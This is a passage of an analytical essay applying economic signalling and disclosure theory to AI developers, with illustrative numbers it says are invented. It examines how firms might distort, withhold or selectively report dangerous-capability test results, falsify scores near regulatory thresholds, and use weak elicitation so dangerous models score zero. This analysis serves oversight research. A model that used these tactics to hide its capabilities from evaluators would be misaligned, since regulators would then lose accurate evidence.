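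The leader may not need to drive the follower out of business. In a passage that Bolton and colleagues quote, Milgrom describes a firm in a fast-changing industry that cuts prices sharply when a newcomer enters, to discourage it from developing new products. The newcomer will then expect to earn less in future, whether it blames its poor profits on its competitor's aggression or on something else. It might stay in business but stop investing. An AI developer could likewise drop one line of research and continue with others.

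### Why alarm could deter a rival or spur it on

Warning a rival about danger may not discourage it, because danger often comes with capability. If a leader announces that its new model can break into well-defended computers, a follower learns both that the approach is hazardous and that it works.

Suppose the warning raises the follower's estimates of the approach's power and danger by 4 points each, and that each point of power is worth $3 million to the follower. If most of the harm would fall on other people, the follower might expect to pay only $1 million for each point of danger. The warning then makes the research $8 million more attractive. If the law made the follower pay $5 million for each point of danger, the same warning would make the research $8 million less attractive. A leader that wants to scare off its rivals therefore needs regulators or courts to take the danger seriously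 too. So does a leader that sincerely wants everyone to slow down, because otherwise its honest warning may speed its rivals up.

A leader in Harrington's position would emphasise cost instead. It could announce an enormous bill for safety testing to make the follower worry about facing a similar one, though this would presumably worry the leader's own investors too.

A firm sometimes wants to encourage its rival instead. In Ruiz-Aliseda's model, neither firm is going to leave the market, so each wants the other to compete less fiercely. Both can see prices but not how much the other spends on advertising. If advertising is expensive enough, each firm advertises less than it otherwise would, which makes its rival's product look more popular than it is. A confident rival has less reason to cut its price. Ruiz-Aliseda adds that the results are the same if each firm sees the other's advertising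 with a tiny error, so an almost clear view of the hidden action may not be enough to stop the jamming. Similarly, a leading AI developer might be happy for a follower to overestimate its own success in a part of the market that the leader doesn't want.

To recognise predation, one has to know why a firm acted, because the same action may have good uses. Bolton and colleagues define a predatory price as one that maximises profit only because it harms competition, but acknowledge that price cuts are also typical of healthy competition. The equivalent test for an AI developer is whether it would have taken a precaution, or issued a warning, if no rival had been watching. A leader that had found an approach too dangerous could try to pass this test by taking a step that a leader with a promising approach would not, such as closing the project and letting its researchers go. Keeping the model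 off the market while using it internally would be less convincing, because a leader with a valuable secret might do the same.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) considers how AI developers show that their work benefits society. In the basic model, a sender sees how a coin has landed and chooses one of two messages. A receiver sees the message but not the coin. If both want the receiver to know the truth, then with enough feedback they will settle on a shared meaning for each message. Rosenstock extends this to anything a developer visibly does or fails to do, from an independent audit to a press release, and points out that one act can mean different things to a competitor and a regulator. For example, a public warning that alerts a regulator to a hazard may also alert a competitor to an opportunity.

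The framework assumes that the audience can see the signal, perhaps with some noise. It covers hidden actions through what Rosenstock calls fakeability, or how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. Rosenstock also cautions against assuming that a misleading signal was meant to mislead, since the sender may have had no particular intention. Visible precautions can also help companies cooperate, which matters because a well-meaning developer may be unable to keep up good practices if its competitors don't adopt them. A follower that dismissed every precaution as an attempt to slow it down would miss an offer to cooperate.

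### Waiting to learn from a rival's release

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI technology now or later. Either technology may turn out to be unsafe, and the firm responsible would pay for only part of the harm. Releasing first wins a firm a larger share of the market, but waiting lets it run an imperfect private test and watch what happens to its rival. Because the firms use similar methods, one firm's accident is evidence about the other's technology.

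Competition can then make firms release too early or wait too long. If private tests are perfect, firms learn nothing from an early release, but both may still rush to get ahead. If the two technologies carry exactly the same risk and private tests are poor, each firm may prefer the other to go first. One or both then wait, even though they would make more total profit if both released early. Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, rushing gives way to too much waiting, and eventually neither firm releases early and competition makes no difference.

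They also find that when private tests are more informative than a rival's release, an early release by one firm makes the other more eager to follow immediately. Each may then rush only because it expects the other to. A related model by Catherine Bobtcheff, Raphaël Levy and Thomas Mariotti, which Choi and colleagues discuss, leaves out safety but gives each firm private information about a risky project. In that model, disclosing the information can either ease or worsen the rush to invest.

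Choi and colleagues assume that an early release shows the whole market whether the technology is safe, which leaves no room for signal jamming. If a leader could hide its accidents or blame them on careless users, its rival would learn less by waiting and would have to rely more on its own tests. Under those conditions, firms rush because they fear being left behind. A leader that exaggerated its accidents could instead make its rival hold back, if the rival believed that the two technologies carried similar risks. The leader would then keep its larger share of the market for longer.

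## Theory: when correcting for bias does not restore the information

An audience can subtract a distortion only if it knows how large the distortion was. In the basic career-concerns model, the audience can calculate the distortion that is best for the developer from the gain v and the cost c. Real regulators rarely know either number. A regulator who is unsure of them learns less than it would from undistorted evidence, even if it is perfectly rational and corrects for the average distortion. It also learns less if hidden actions add noise or make different danger levels look alike. People who correct by different amounts can draw different conclusions from the same score. Economists worked out these results for company accounts, exams, politics and product approval. The applications to AI developers are new, and their numbers are invented.

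### When the audience does not know the developer's motive

In 2000 Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia published a model of a manager who reports a company's earnings to the stock market. Nguyen (2015) describes it in *Reporting Bias*. The manager observes the earnings and can add a bias to the report, at a cost that grows with the square of the bias. Only she knows how much she gains for each unit by which the share price rises. This amount can be negative, for instance if she is about to buy shares. Investors know only the distribution of this amount across managers.

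The same steps work for a developer whose test score is y = θ + a + ε. As before, a developer that gains v for each point of perceived danger pushes the score by a = vλ/c. But now v differs between developers, with variance σv², and the audience doesn't know which kind it faces. Suppose that v is unrelated to θ and that everything follows a bell curve. The audience subtracts the average push. The rest of the push varies around zero with variance λ²σv²/c², and the audience can't tell it apart from noise in the test. It therefore joins the noise in the formula for the weight on the evidence:

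λ = σθ² / (σθ² + λ²σv²/c² + σε²)

Here σθ² is the variance of the audience's prior and σε² that of the test's noise. The weight λ appears on both sides because developers push harder when the audience trusts the score more, which in turn makes the audience trust it less. Only one value of λ satisfies the equation. After the audience sees the score, the variance of its belief is σθ²(1 − λ).

With both σθ² and σε² at 100, as in the earlier examples, the results are:

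| Spread of motives (σv²/c²) | Weight on the score (λ) | Standard deviation of the push | Remaining variance of θ | Remaining variance if the test had no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 312.5 | 0.40 | 7 | 60 | 47 |
| 3200 | 0.25 | 14 | 75 | 72 |

The average motive does not appear in the formula, so the loss is the same even if that average is zero and there is no average bias to subtract. In the middle row, where c is 1, suppose one developer gains $20 million for each point of perceived danger and pushes its score up by 8, while another loses $20 million a point and pushes its score down by 8. If an undistorted test would have given both models 60, the audience sees 68 and 52. The audience's estimate starts at 50 and moves to 57.2 for the first model and 50.8 for the second, whereas honest scores would have moved it to 54 for both. These errors cancel out across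 developers, but that does little to help a regulator who has to decide about one model.

Lower trust also reduces the reward for distortion. In the bottom row, the developer that gains $20 million a point pushes its score by only 5 points, because each point moves the audience less. If the audience had kept its weight at 0.5, the standard deviation of the push would have been 28 points instead of 14. But when the audience trusts the score less, it also ignores more of the accurate information in it.

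The last column shows that more accurate tests would not solve the problem. Developers still push the score when all the noise is removed, and they push harder because the audience trusts the score more. When motives vary as much as in the bottom row, a perfectly accurate test reduces the remaining variance only from 75 to 72.

Developers may also prefer that their motives stay uncertain. In the basic model, being able to distort its score left the developer $8 million worse off. Nguyen's slides show that this reverses once the standard deviation of motives is larger than their average. With an average v of 8 and the spread of the middle row, the ability to distort is worth about $20 million to the average developer. The audience subtracts only the average push, so much of the push from developers with unusual motives goes uncorrected. A company whose motives are hard to judge therefore has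 less reason to give up control over its own tests.

Differences in how easily people can game a measure have the same effect as differences in motive. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can do more. Observers want to know the natural action but see only the final one. As the stakes rise, the final action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. If a new law doubled what every developer in the middle row gained or lost from a point of perceived danger, the remaining variance would rise from 60 to about 69. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the action to more observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. For example, a regulator might learn less from a hacking score once investors started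 to read it too.

Higher stakes do not always have this effect. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same Brazilian exam either as a low-stakes check on their schools or to compete for places at top universities. The gap between rich and poor students widened when the stakes were high, which suggests that rich students prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university. A likely reason is that whatever made students prepare well also helped them later. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, likewise find conditions under which gaming a measure improves the matching of people to places, so that perfecting the measure makes matching worse.

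The assumption that v is unrelated to θ therefore matters a great deal for AI. If the developers with the most dangerous models also gain the most from looking dangerous, because a dangerous model looks capable, the push contains some information about θ. If those developers are instead the most anxious to look safe, their pushes hide the differences that a regulator most wants to see.

One could test whether unknown motives are a problem in practice by comparing each company's score with an independent score for the same model. If every company's score were about 5 points too low, a regulator could add 5. Correction would be harder if the gaps varied between companies by more than the noise in the two tests could explain, and if nobody could have predicted them from public information about each company. The variation should also grow when more money depends on the result. So far there is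 only weaker evidence. For example, Sacks suspects Anthropic of exaggerating danger, while Tegmark thinks competition tempts every lab to understate it.

### When hidden actions add noise

*Creating Confusion* (Edmond and Lu, 2021) models a politician who wants to confuse citizens rather than persuade them, so that they make badly informed decisions. The citizens are rational and understand what the politician wants. In equilibrium their beliefs are unbiased, but noisier than they would be without the manipulation.

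The politician in this model knows the truth and can vary the distortion accordingly. Suppose a developer that knows θ shifts its score by half the distance from θ to 50, the danger level the audience expected. A model with a danger level of 70 then scores 60 on average, and one with a danger level of 30 scores 40. Over many models, the average shift is zero. An audience that knows about the shift can undo it by doubling each score's distance from 50, but this also doubles the noise, raising its variance from 100 to 400. The audience's remaining variance about θ is 80, compared with 50 for an undistorted test. In an extension of the model, Edmond and Lu let the politician choose both the average and the variance of the signals.

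A leading developer might want this kind of confusion if a follower were choosing among several lines of research, since a badly informed follower is more likely to pick the wrong one. A company might also want it if regulators would act only on clear evidence. The cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel had a similar interest in keeping a question unresolved.

Edmond and Lu use their model to argue that social media gave citizens better information but also made manipulation easier. If manipulation becomes easy enough, the politician gains and citizens end up worse off, despite their better information. If it becomes only somewhat easier and citizens coordinate well, manipulation backfires, and the politician would be better off unable to manipulate. Automated testing could have both effects on evidence about AI, because it lets outsiders run many more tests but also lets a developer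 run thousands and choose which to show.

A developer can also add noise without knowing how a particular test will turn out. Espinosa and Ray (2022), in *Too Good To Be True?*, consider an agent who cannot change their average result but can secretly make it more or less variable. Their employer wants to keep good agents and dismiss bad ones. If she keeps everyone who scores above the midpoint between the two types' averages, good agents make their results as steady as they can, while bad agents gamble on a lucky high score. Most extremely high scores then come from bad agents, so the employer has to reject those as well. When there is little background noise, in the only nontrivial equilibrium she keeps agents with good but unspectacular results.

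Suppose a regulator must decide whether a model has a danger level of 40 or 60. The developer of the safer model tests it thoroughly, so its score has a standard deviation of 5. The developer of the more dangerous model makes only a few attempts, so its score has a standard deviation of 20. A score of 40 is between six and seven times as likely to come from the safer model. A score of 20 is about 100 times as likely to come from the more dangerous model, even though it looks more reassuring than a score of 40.

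One sign of deliberate noise would be that a developer published a single run of a test it could easily have repeated, especially if it had reason to expect an unwelcome answer. Its scores would then be sometimes higher and sometimes lower than independent ones, with little or no difference on average. Honest scores will vary too, because testing methods are still immature. Checking the developer's results on tests where it has nothing to gain or lose would help distinguish the two causes. If only its high-stakes results are erratic, immature methods are a poor explanation.

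### When different danger levels produce the same result

Suppose a regulator blocks any model that scores above 60 on a test with no noise. A developer will lower a score by at most 10 points, because beyond that the effort outweighs the value of approval. A developer whose model would have scored 62 lowers the score by 2, and one whose model would have scored 70 lowers it by 10. Both report 60, and so does every developer in between. Even if the regulator knows exactly why developers lower their scores and how much effort it takes, it can't tell these models apart. If every developer had lowered its score by 10, the regulator could have recovered the original scores by adding 10 back, but developers have no reason to go below 60.

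Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study this problem using the example of carmakers that fitted "defeat devices", which made cars run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. In their model, a company can secretly falsify what goes into a test, and larger falsifications cost more. The regulator knows how much falsification costs but must make a yes-or-no decision. Perez-Richet and Skreta contrast this with Frankel and Kartik's framework, where falsification does not reduce the information if gaming ability is public, because better types falsify to higher levels and can still be told apart from worse ones.

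If falsification costs nothing, no test that developers can secretly falsify can convey any information, and the regulator has to rely on its prior. If falsification is expensive enough, the regulator can avoid every mistake by making the standard stricter than it needs to be. In the example above, it could lower the limit from 60 to 50. Developers of acceptable models, with true scores up to 60, would then falsify their way to 50, while developers of models above 60 would find it too expensive. The regulator would make the right decisions but still wouldn't know how dangerous each approved model was.

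Between those extremes, even the best possible test makes mistakes. Perez-Richet and Skreta illustrate their results with three falsification costs. At the lowest, the best test approves only 80% of products that meet the standard, and about 13% of those that just miss it. At the middle cost, it approves every product that meets the standard, but also about 13% of those that just miss it. The mistakes disappear only at the highest cost.

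A pass mark can also favour the developer when the audience's beliefs are right on average. *Equilibrium Persuasion* (Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda, 2015) models an applicant who knows their own ability and can work to raise a noisy exam score, and an admissions officer who can only accept or reject. Applicants close to the pass mark try hardest, so expected scores cluster just above it and leave a gap just below. Someone who scores exactly at the mark is therefore more likely to have had bad luck than good luck. The officer knows this, so she sets the mark lower than she would if applicants at the mark had average luck. As a result, she accepts more applicants than she would if nobody could influence their scores.

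Holding some applicants to a higher standard doesn't fully help either. If one group can afford coaching, the officer will set a higher mark for that group, but its scores will also cluster more tightly, and she will still accept a larger share of it than of an equally able group without coaching. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda note that students from British private schools are more likely to get into top universities but 5% less likely to earn a first-class degree there, which fits the model. The model assumes that abilities are evenly spread around the pass mark and that good and bad luck are equally likely. Under similar assumptions, a regulator could be stricter with a developer known for polishing its results and still approve too many of its AI models.

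Even without a pass mark, a test with a limited scale can hide differences between models. Once a model solves every task in a hacking test, a more dangerous model cannot score higher, so a developer that wants its model to look dangerous only needs to raise a nearly perfect score to a perfect one. A developer that wants its model to look safe can use so little elicitation that a model with modest abilities and one with serious abilities may both score zero.

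Evidence of this would be a cluster of scores just on the favourable side of a threshold, with few on the other side. But companies release only a handful of leading models each year, so such a pattern could take a long time to emerge. A quicker check would be to retest the models that only just passed, with more attempts and better tools, and see how many cross the threshold. Records of when testing stopped would also help, because a developer could produce a cluster without falsifying anything if it kept testing until it got a welcome result and then stopped.

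### When people correct by different amounts

So far everyone in the audience has understood the developer's incentives. In the basic example, readers who corrected for the push ended at the right belief of 55, while naive readers, who took the score at face value, ended at 57. Both kinds of reader move their belief by half a point for each extra point of score, so the developer pushes equally hard whether or not some readers are naive, but when some are, the push raises the average belief. If half the legislators voting on a safety law are naive, the legislators' average belief is 56, and even a rival that corrected perfectly will have to obey the law they pass.

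Some readers may understand how a test works and still accept a convenient explanation of its result. In *The Design and Interpretation of Information*, a sender can propose an interpretation after the audience has seen the evidence, and the audience adopts it if it makes that evidence look more likely than the true interpretation does. Suppose a regulator expected a score of 50 and sees 64. The developer explains that this version of the test reads 14 points too high. That explanation makes 64 the expected score, and about 1.6 times as likely as it was under the regulator's original understanding of the test. A regulator who judges explanations only by how well they fit would accept this one and return to an estimate of 50. The explanation could be true, but its good fit is not evidence that it is, because the developer chose it after seeing the score.

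Even a sophisticated audience can disagree about how much to subtract. The regulators who had read Sacks and Tegmark ended 8 points apart after seeing the same score. If the developer runs all the tests in the same way, more tests move them slightly further apart, because each becomes more confident in the evidence but still corrects it by a different amount. After ten tests with an average score of 60, the weight on the evidence rises from 0.8 to 0.98, and the gap between the regulators grows from 8 points to nearly 10. They need evidence about the developer's conduct, which more scores cannot provide.

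The best way to detect naivety is to see how people react when a hidden action comes to light. A reader who had already allowed for human help in the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA would not have changed their opinion much on learning about it. Sophisticated readers who are unsure of a developer's motives will also revise their beliefs after such a discovery, but over many cases they should find that they had corrected too much about as often as too little, while naive readers will repeatedly find that they had corrected too little. To measure disagreement, one could show regulators and rivals the same score and ask how many points they would add or subtract.

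### How much an audience can recover

Audiences usually have more information than a single score from an unfamiliar developer. If they learn what the developer wants, the top row of the table applies again, and the remaining variance is 50. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) describes the general case. If people differ only in the quality the observer cares about, and those with more of it find it easier to take higher actions, there is an equilibrium in which manipulation hides no information.

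Knowing more about motives can increase distortion. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) explains that investors who are less unsure about managers' incentives react more strongly to their reports, which gives managers more reason to bias them. Moving from the bottom row of the table to the middle one raises the push of the developer with a v of 20 from 5 points to 8, but lowers the remaining variance from 75 to 60. Someone who measured only the distortion would conclude that things had got worse.

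An independent test helps even if it is no more accurate than the developer's own. If a regulator adds a test with a noise variance of 100 that the developer cannot influence, the remaining variance falls from 60 to 36 in the middle row and from 75 to 41 in the bottom one. With the same test and known motives, it would be 33, so the added test removes most of the damage done by unknown motives. It also helps far more than making the developer's own test perfect. *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (Brody and Yuasa, 2025) shows that disinformation can have the opposite of its intended effect when a rational person combines it with a genuine source. One condition is that the genuine source is clear enough relative to its noise.

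Extra sources also change what developers choose to do. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* looks at several senders who try to influence the same audience. When falsifying evidence is costly, each sender reveals more if others are supplying evidence too. When disclosure is costly, each may reveal less, since a sender with good news can leave it to the others to convince the audience. For example, a developer that expected an outside laboratory to publish a thorough biology test might reasonably decide not to publish its own. Outside testers are independent only if the developer cannot influence them. If they rely on the developer for access to the model, or use its tools and settings, its hidden actions may shift their scores too.

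Repeated observation reduces the uncertainty more slowly. Suppose a developer in the middle row releases four models, pushing each score in the same way, and the true danger of each later becomes known. The audience can compare the scores with the true dangers and learn something about the developer's motive. By the fifth model, the remaining variance is about 55, roughly halfway between 60, when the motive is unknown, and 50, when it is known. A developer that realised this might push less at first to build trust, and the audience would have to allow for that as well.

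This kind of learning depends on the developer's motive staying the same, and that motive may change when the company prepares to sell shares. It also depends on the audience later finding out how dangerous the model was. Accidents can show that a model was more dangerous than its score suggested. But if a developer warns of a danger, takes precautions and nothing happens, the audience can't tell whether the warning was exaggerated or the precautions worked.

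## Theory: staged precautions, selective red-teaming and timed announcements

A developer that warns of a danger and then guards against it removes some of the evidence that could have shown whether the warning was right. Developers can also influence the evidence by choosing which tests to run and publish, and when to announce the results. Economists have studied similar choices in stock markets, drug trials and election campaigns. The applications to AI are again new, and their numbers are invented.

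### When a restricted release is a costly signal

In a staged release, a developer gives a model first to a few selected users, and to others later or never, citing safety. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview. The audience can see the restriction, but not what the developer gives up by imposing it or why the developer chose it. The developer may fear misuse, but it may also lack the computing capacity to serve everyone, or expect to earn more by selling exclusive access at a high price.

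Suppose a developer has plenty of capacity and knows whether its model is dangerous. Holding the model back for six months costs it $50 million in lost sales. If the model is dangerous, holding it back also avoids an expected $40 million in lawsuits and other losses, so the net cost is only $10 million. The developer gains $30 million if the audience believes the model is dangerous, perhaps because customers infer that it is powerful. A developer with a dangerous model will then restrict it and a developer with a safe one won't, so the audience can tell from the developer's choice whether the model is dangerous.

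If that belief were worth $60 million, both developers would restrict their models for six months and the audience would learn nothing. The developer of the dangerous model could still show that it is dangerous by waiting longer, much as Milgrom and Roberts's low-cost incumbent charges a price too low for a high-cost firm to copy. If the losses build up evenly, a restriction of a little over seven months would cost the developer of a safe model more than $60 million, but the developer of a dangerous model only about $12 million.

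This reasoning fails if the developer is short of chips. A company that can serve only a few customers loses nothing by announcing that it will serve only a few. Suppose the audience initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that developers always restrict dangerous models. If a tenth of developers with safe models would restrict them anyway for lack of chips, a restriction should raise the audience's estimate to 71%. If half would, it should raise the estimate only to 33%, and if all would, the estimate should stay at 20%.

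A developer that restricts access to its model may be both afraid of the model and short of chips. It is then telling the truth when it cites safety, but the restriction is weak evidence of danger because the chip shortage alone would have led the developer to impose it.

The details of a restriction can help the audience work out why the developer imposed it. A chip shortage explains why a developer has few customers, but not why it turns away an advertising company that would pay more than the hospitals it accepts. A developer that restricted access to sell exclusivity would also accept the advertising company. The audience can also learn from when the restriction ends. If chips were the problem, the developer should open access when new ones arrive, whereas a developer worried about misuse should wait until its safeguards are ready.

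CSET cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments. A regulator might see a six-month delay as a great sacrifice even if the developer never planned to sell the model sooner.

### How a precaution changes the evidence about danger

Suppose a developer warns that criminals could use its new model to attack hospitals' computers, and the audience gives the warning a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, an unrestricted release has an 80% chance of leading to a major attack within a year. If it is wrong, there will be no attack. After an unrestricted release, a year without an attack would lower the audience's estimate that the warning was right from 50% to 17%.

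Now suppose the developer restricts the model, which cuts the chance of an attack by nine-tenths, to 8%. A quiet year is then almost as likely if the warning was right as if it was wrong, and the audience's estimate falls only to 48%. If the precaution worked perfectly, the estimate would stay at 50%. The precaution obscures the evidence, as the incumbent's price cut did when it left sound and unsound entrants with the same loss, although the developer may not have intended this.

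When a precaution prevents only some of the harm, the audience can try to estimate how much there would have been without it. If four attacks succeed and the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, there were probably about 40 attempts. If the safeguards stop only half, there were probably about eight. So a developer that overstates how well its safeguards work will make its model look more dangerous as well as making itself look more competent.

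Even if the audience knows that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, it can estimate the number of attempts only imprecisely. Chance could easily have produced two or six successful attacks instead of four, and the estimate would then have been 20 or 60 attempts instead of 40. A count that included blocked attempts would be more accurate, but the developer would normally keep that count.

A staged release can also add evidence, because the selected users may find dangers that the developer missed. This helps most when they can publish freely. If the developer picks the users and their publications need its approval, it can choose which of their results become public, as well as which of its own.

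### Why withholding a result can reveal it

Red-teaming means attacking or probing a model to find harmful abilities or behaviour, and the developer can publish the results or keep them to itself. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a sceptical audience can sometimes leave a sender no reason to hide anything. Economists call this unravelling.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the argument using students who decide whether to reveal their grade averages, which are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs, everyone else will seem to have an average of 2.9, so students above 2.9 do better by revealing theirs. The remaining students will then seem to have an average of 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs as well. This continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing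 to gain by revealing it.

The same logic applies to a developer that wants its model to look safe. If everyone knows the developer ran a biology test, it will publish any result better than the audience would otherwise assume, so the audience will end up assuming the worst about an unpublished result.

The argument requires that everyone knows the developer has a result, that publishing it costs nothing and that the audience can verify it. Everyone must also know which way the developer wants to push the audience's belief. This last condition is a particular problem for AI because, if some developers want to look safe and others dangerous, an unpublished result could be either alarming or unremarkable.

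### When the audience does not know which tests exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold news that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. He answers that investors can't be sure the manager has any news. A manager with bad news can pass for one who knows nothing, because a manager who knows nothing can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, develop the same idea and find that managers disclose only some of their news.

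Suppose danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every developer wants to look safe. Some developers never ran the test. The audience's estimate for a silent developer is then an average of 50, for those that ran no test, and something much higher for those that are hiding a result. A developer publishes its score if it is lower than this estimate. Smith's equations give the following results:

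| Chance that a developer ran no test | Scores that developers withhold | Share of tested developers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Above 91 | 9% |
| 10% | Above 76 | 24% |
| 20% | Above 69 | 31% |
| 50% | Above 59 | 41% |

In each row, the score at which developers stop publishing is also the audience's estimate of the danger level of a silent developer's model. If there is a 20% chance that no test was run, the audience will estimate a danger level of 69 for a silent developer whose model scored 95. It will make the same estimate for a developer that ran no test, whose model has an expected danger level of only 50. The audience is right on average but can't tell the two developers apart.

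Developers in this model still publish some bad news, because even in the bottom row they reveal scores between 50 and 59. Smith also shows that if scores follow a bell curve, the share of developers that publish depends only on the chance that they have a result, not on the average or spread of the scores. An increase in secrecy would therefore not imply that models had become more dangerous, provided that the audience already knew the average level of danger.

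Unravelling can also fail when disclosure has a downside for the discloser, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s. If publishing a result hurt a developer as much as looking 10 points more dangerous, developers with scores above 80 would stay silent even if everyone knew they had run the test. A developer can have an honest reason to see harm in publishing, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen might help the next person do it. That harm would be greatest for the most dangerous models, which are the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

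These models may exaggerate how much developers will hide. Smith notes that real firms disclose bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. Marinovic and Varas (2016), who study disclosure by firms that risk being sued, mention GlaxoSmithKline employees who told the government that the company had concealed two internal studies. An AI developer has less to gain from hiding bad news if its staff might report it.

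### Publishing the best of several results

Suppose the developer wants its model to look dangerous and can run the same noisy test as often as it likes. Each result is right on average, but the highest of several tends to be too high. If the noise in each result has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten results will exceed the true danger level by about 15 points on average.

An audience that knows the number of runs, n, can subtract the average excess. If the published score is 70, the corrected score is 70 after one run but about 51 after twenty. The table uses the earlier prior, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, and assumes that the audience weighs the corrected score by its accuracy.

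| Runs (n) | Average excess of the highest result, in standard deviations | Average excess in points | Remaining variance if the audience knows n and sees only the highest result | Remaining variance if the audience sees every result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 41 | 33 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 | 31 | 17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 26 | 9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 22 | 5 |

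If the audience knows there were twenty runs, it learns more from the highest result than from a single result reported without selection, because the highest of twenty varies less. Its standard deviation is only about half that of a single result. The highest result is still much less informative than all twenty.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, study questions such as whether an examiner should choose exam questions at random or let the student pick from a longer list. They prove that when the audience knows the results were selected, the effect depends on how common extreme results are. If noise follows a bell curve, selection always helps the audience. If it follows an exponential distribution, in which very high results are less rare, selection always hurts. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, which lies between the two, selection makes no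 difference. A model that occasionally produces an extremely alarming transcript may be closer to the exponential case.

An audience that doesn't know n is worse off, because a high score could come from a dangerous model or from many runs of the test. If the developer is equally likely to have run the test once or twenty times, the remaining variance is nearly 60, compared with 50 for a single honest result. The loss is smaller when the possible values of n are close together. If n is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the remaining variance is about 48, so the selected result is still slightly more informative than a single honest one. Di Tillio and colleagues likewise find that uncertainty about n tends to hurt the audience, but that selected evidence can remain more useful than random evidence.

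The paper compares the choice of n, the number of times the sender runs the test, to the effort of Holmström's manager, except that each hidden run also gives the sender private information, which it uses to decide what to show. In the Gumbel case all the extra runs are wasted, and the sender would be better off if it could promise to run the test only once.

To estimate n, an audience needs to know what the runs cost, because a developer will stop when another run costs more than it is worth. In the table, a second run raises the highest score by 5.6 points on average, while going from ten runs to twenty adds about a third of a point per run. If automated testing makes runs almost free, n could be very large, and outsiders would have trouble telling 100 runs from 10,000.

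Selective reporting doesn't always hurt an audience, even one that fails to notice it. Suppose a developer seeking approval shows the better of two safety results to a regulator that thinks there is only one. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if the regulator was undecided beforehand and the noise in the results is symmetric, the harm from extra mistaken approvals exactly equals the benefit from fewer mistaken rejections. If the noise follows a bell curve and the regulator was strongly inclined to reject, the regulator can gain from the selection. Neither case applies to an AI regulator whose starting point is to allow new models.

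Reporting the best result can be accurate, depending on why results vary. If they vary because graders are inconsistent, the highest score is partly luck. But if a model breaks into a computer on one attempt in twenty, it is capable of breaking in, and an attacker can also make twenty attempts. So a developer gives a fair picture of the danger if it reports the best of twenty attempts and discloses that it did.

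### Testing too little

A developer that wants to look safe can instead publish the lowest of several scores, which on average will understate the true danger level by the same amounts. It can also make too few attempts for the danger to show. Unlike withholding a result, this weak elicitation leaves no record of the danger for anyone to find.

If a model completes a dangerous task on 2% of independent attempts, a test with one attempt will nearly always find nothing, but an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A reader can calculate the attacker's chances if the developer reports the success rate per attempt, but not if it reports only that the model failed the test.

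Publishing the number of attempts helps less when there were few of them. The audience can correct for the number, but an estimate from a few attempts is still very uncertain. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all of ten attempts about one time in 20, so ten straight failures hardly rule out a serious danger. After 300 straight failures, the same reasoning would rule out any success rate above about 1%.

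The effect of better tools, clearer instructions or more time is harder to calculate. An outsider who knows that a model failed without a web browser can't work out how it would have done with one. The developer may have left out the browser to keep the score low, or because its testers were in a hurry.

### When hidden tests produce more evidence

If regulators require a developer to reveal every test result, the developer may decide to run fewer tests. Herresthal (2020), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, describes a 1985 model by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite in which a seller can test a product's quality for free. If the law forces the seller to disclose the result, the seller doesn't run the test, and buyers accept its claim of ignorance. If disclosure is voluntary, the seller runs the test and publishes the result if it is good, and buyers infer from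 silence that the result was bad.

In Herresthal's own model, a company and a regulator both want to keep a clearly unsafe product off the market but disagree about borderline cases. The company can test the product repeatedly. If the regulator can see the tests, the company may stop early because it fears that a mildly bad result would lead the regulator to reject a product the company still wants to sell.

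As a simplified AI example, suppose a developer's test has a 70% chance of finding no problem, a 25% chance of finding a mild one and a 5% chance of finding a severe one. Releasing the model earns the developer $10 million if there is no problem and $6 million if the problem is mild, but costs it $20 million if the problem is severe. The regulator will approve an untested model but block one found to have even a mild problem.

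If the developer releases the model without testing, it earns $7.5 million on average. If it tests in public, it can release the model only when there is no problem, and earns $7 million. If it tests in private, it can cancel the release only when the problem is severe, and earns $8.5 million. It will therefore test in private but not in public. The regulator is better off with private testing than with none, because private testing keeps at least the most dangerous models off the market. The regulator would do better if it could require a public test.

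Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, also finds that secrecy can increase research. When nobody can see how much research a company does, the company has a reason to do more, so that it has more good results to choose from. The audience anticipates this and assumes any missing results are bad, so in equilibrium the company discloses everything it found. The company is worse off because it paid for the extra research, but society may gain. This result requires an audience that can predict how much research the company did. The audience in Dye's model can't, so the company can keep hiding bad results.

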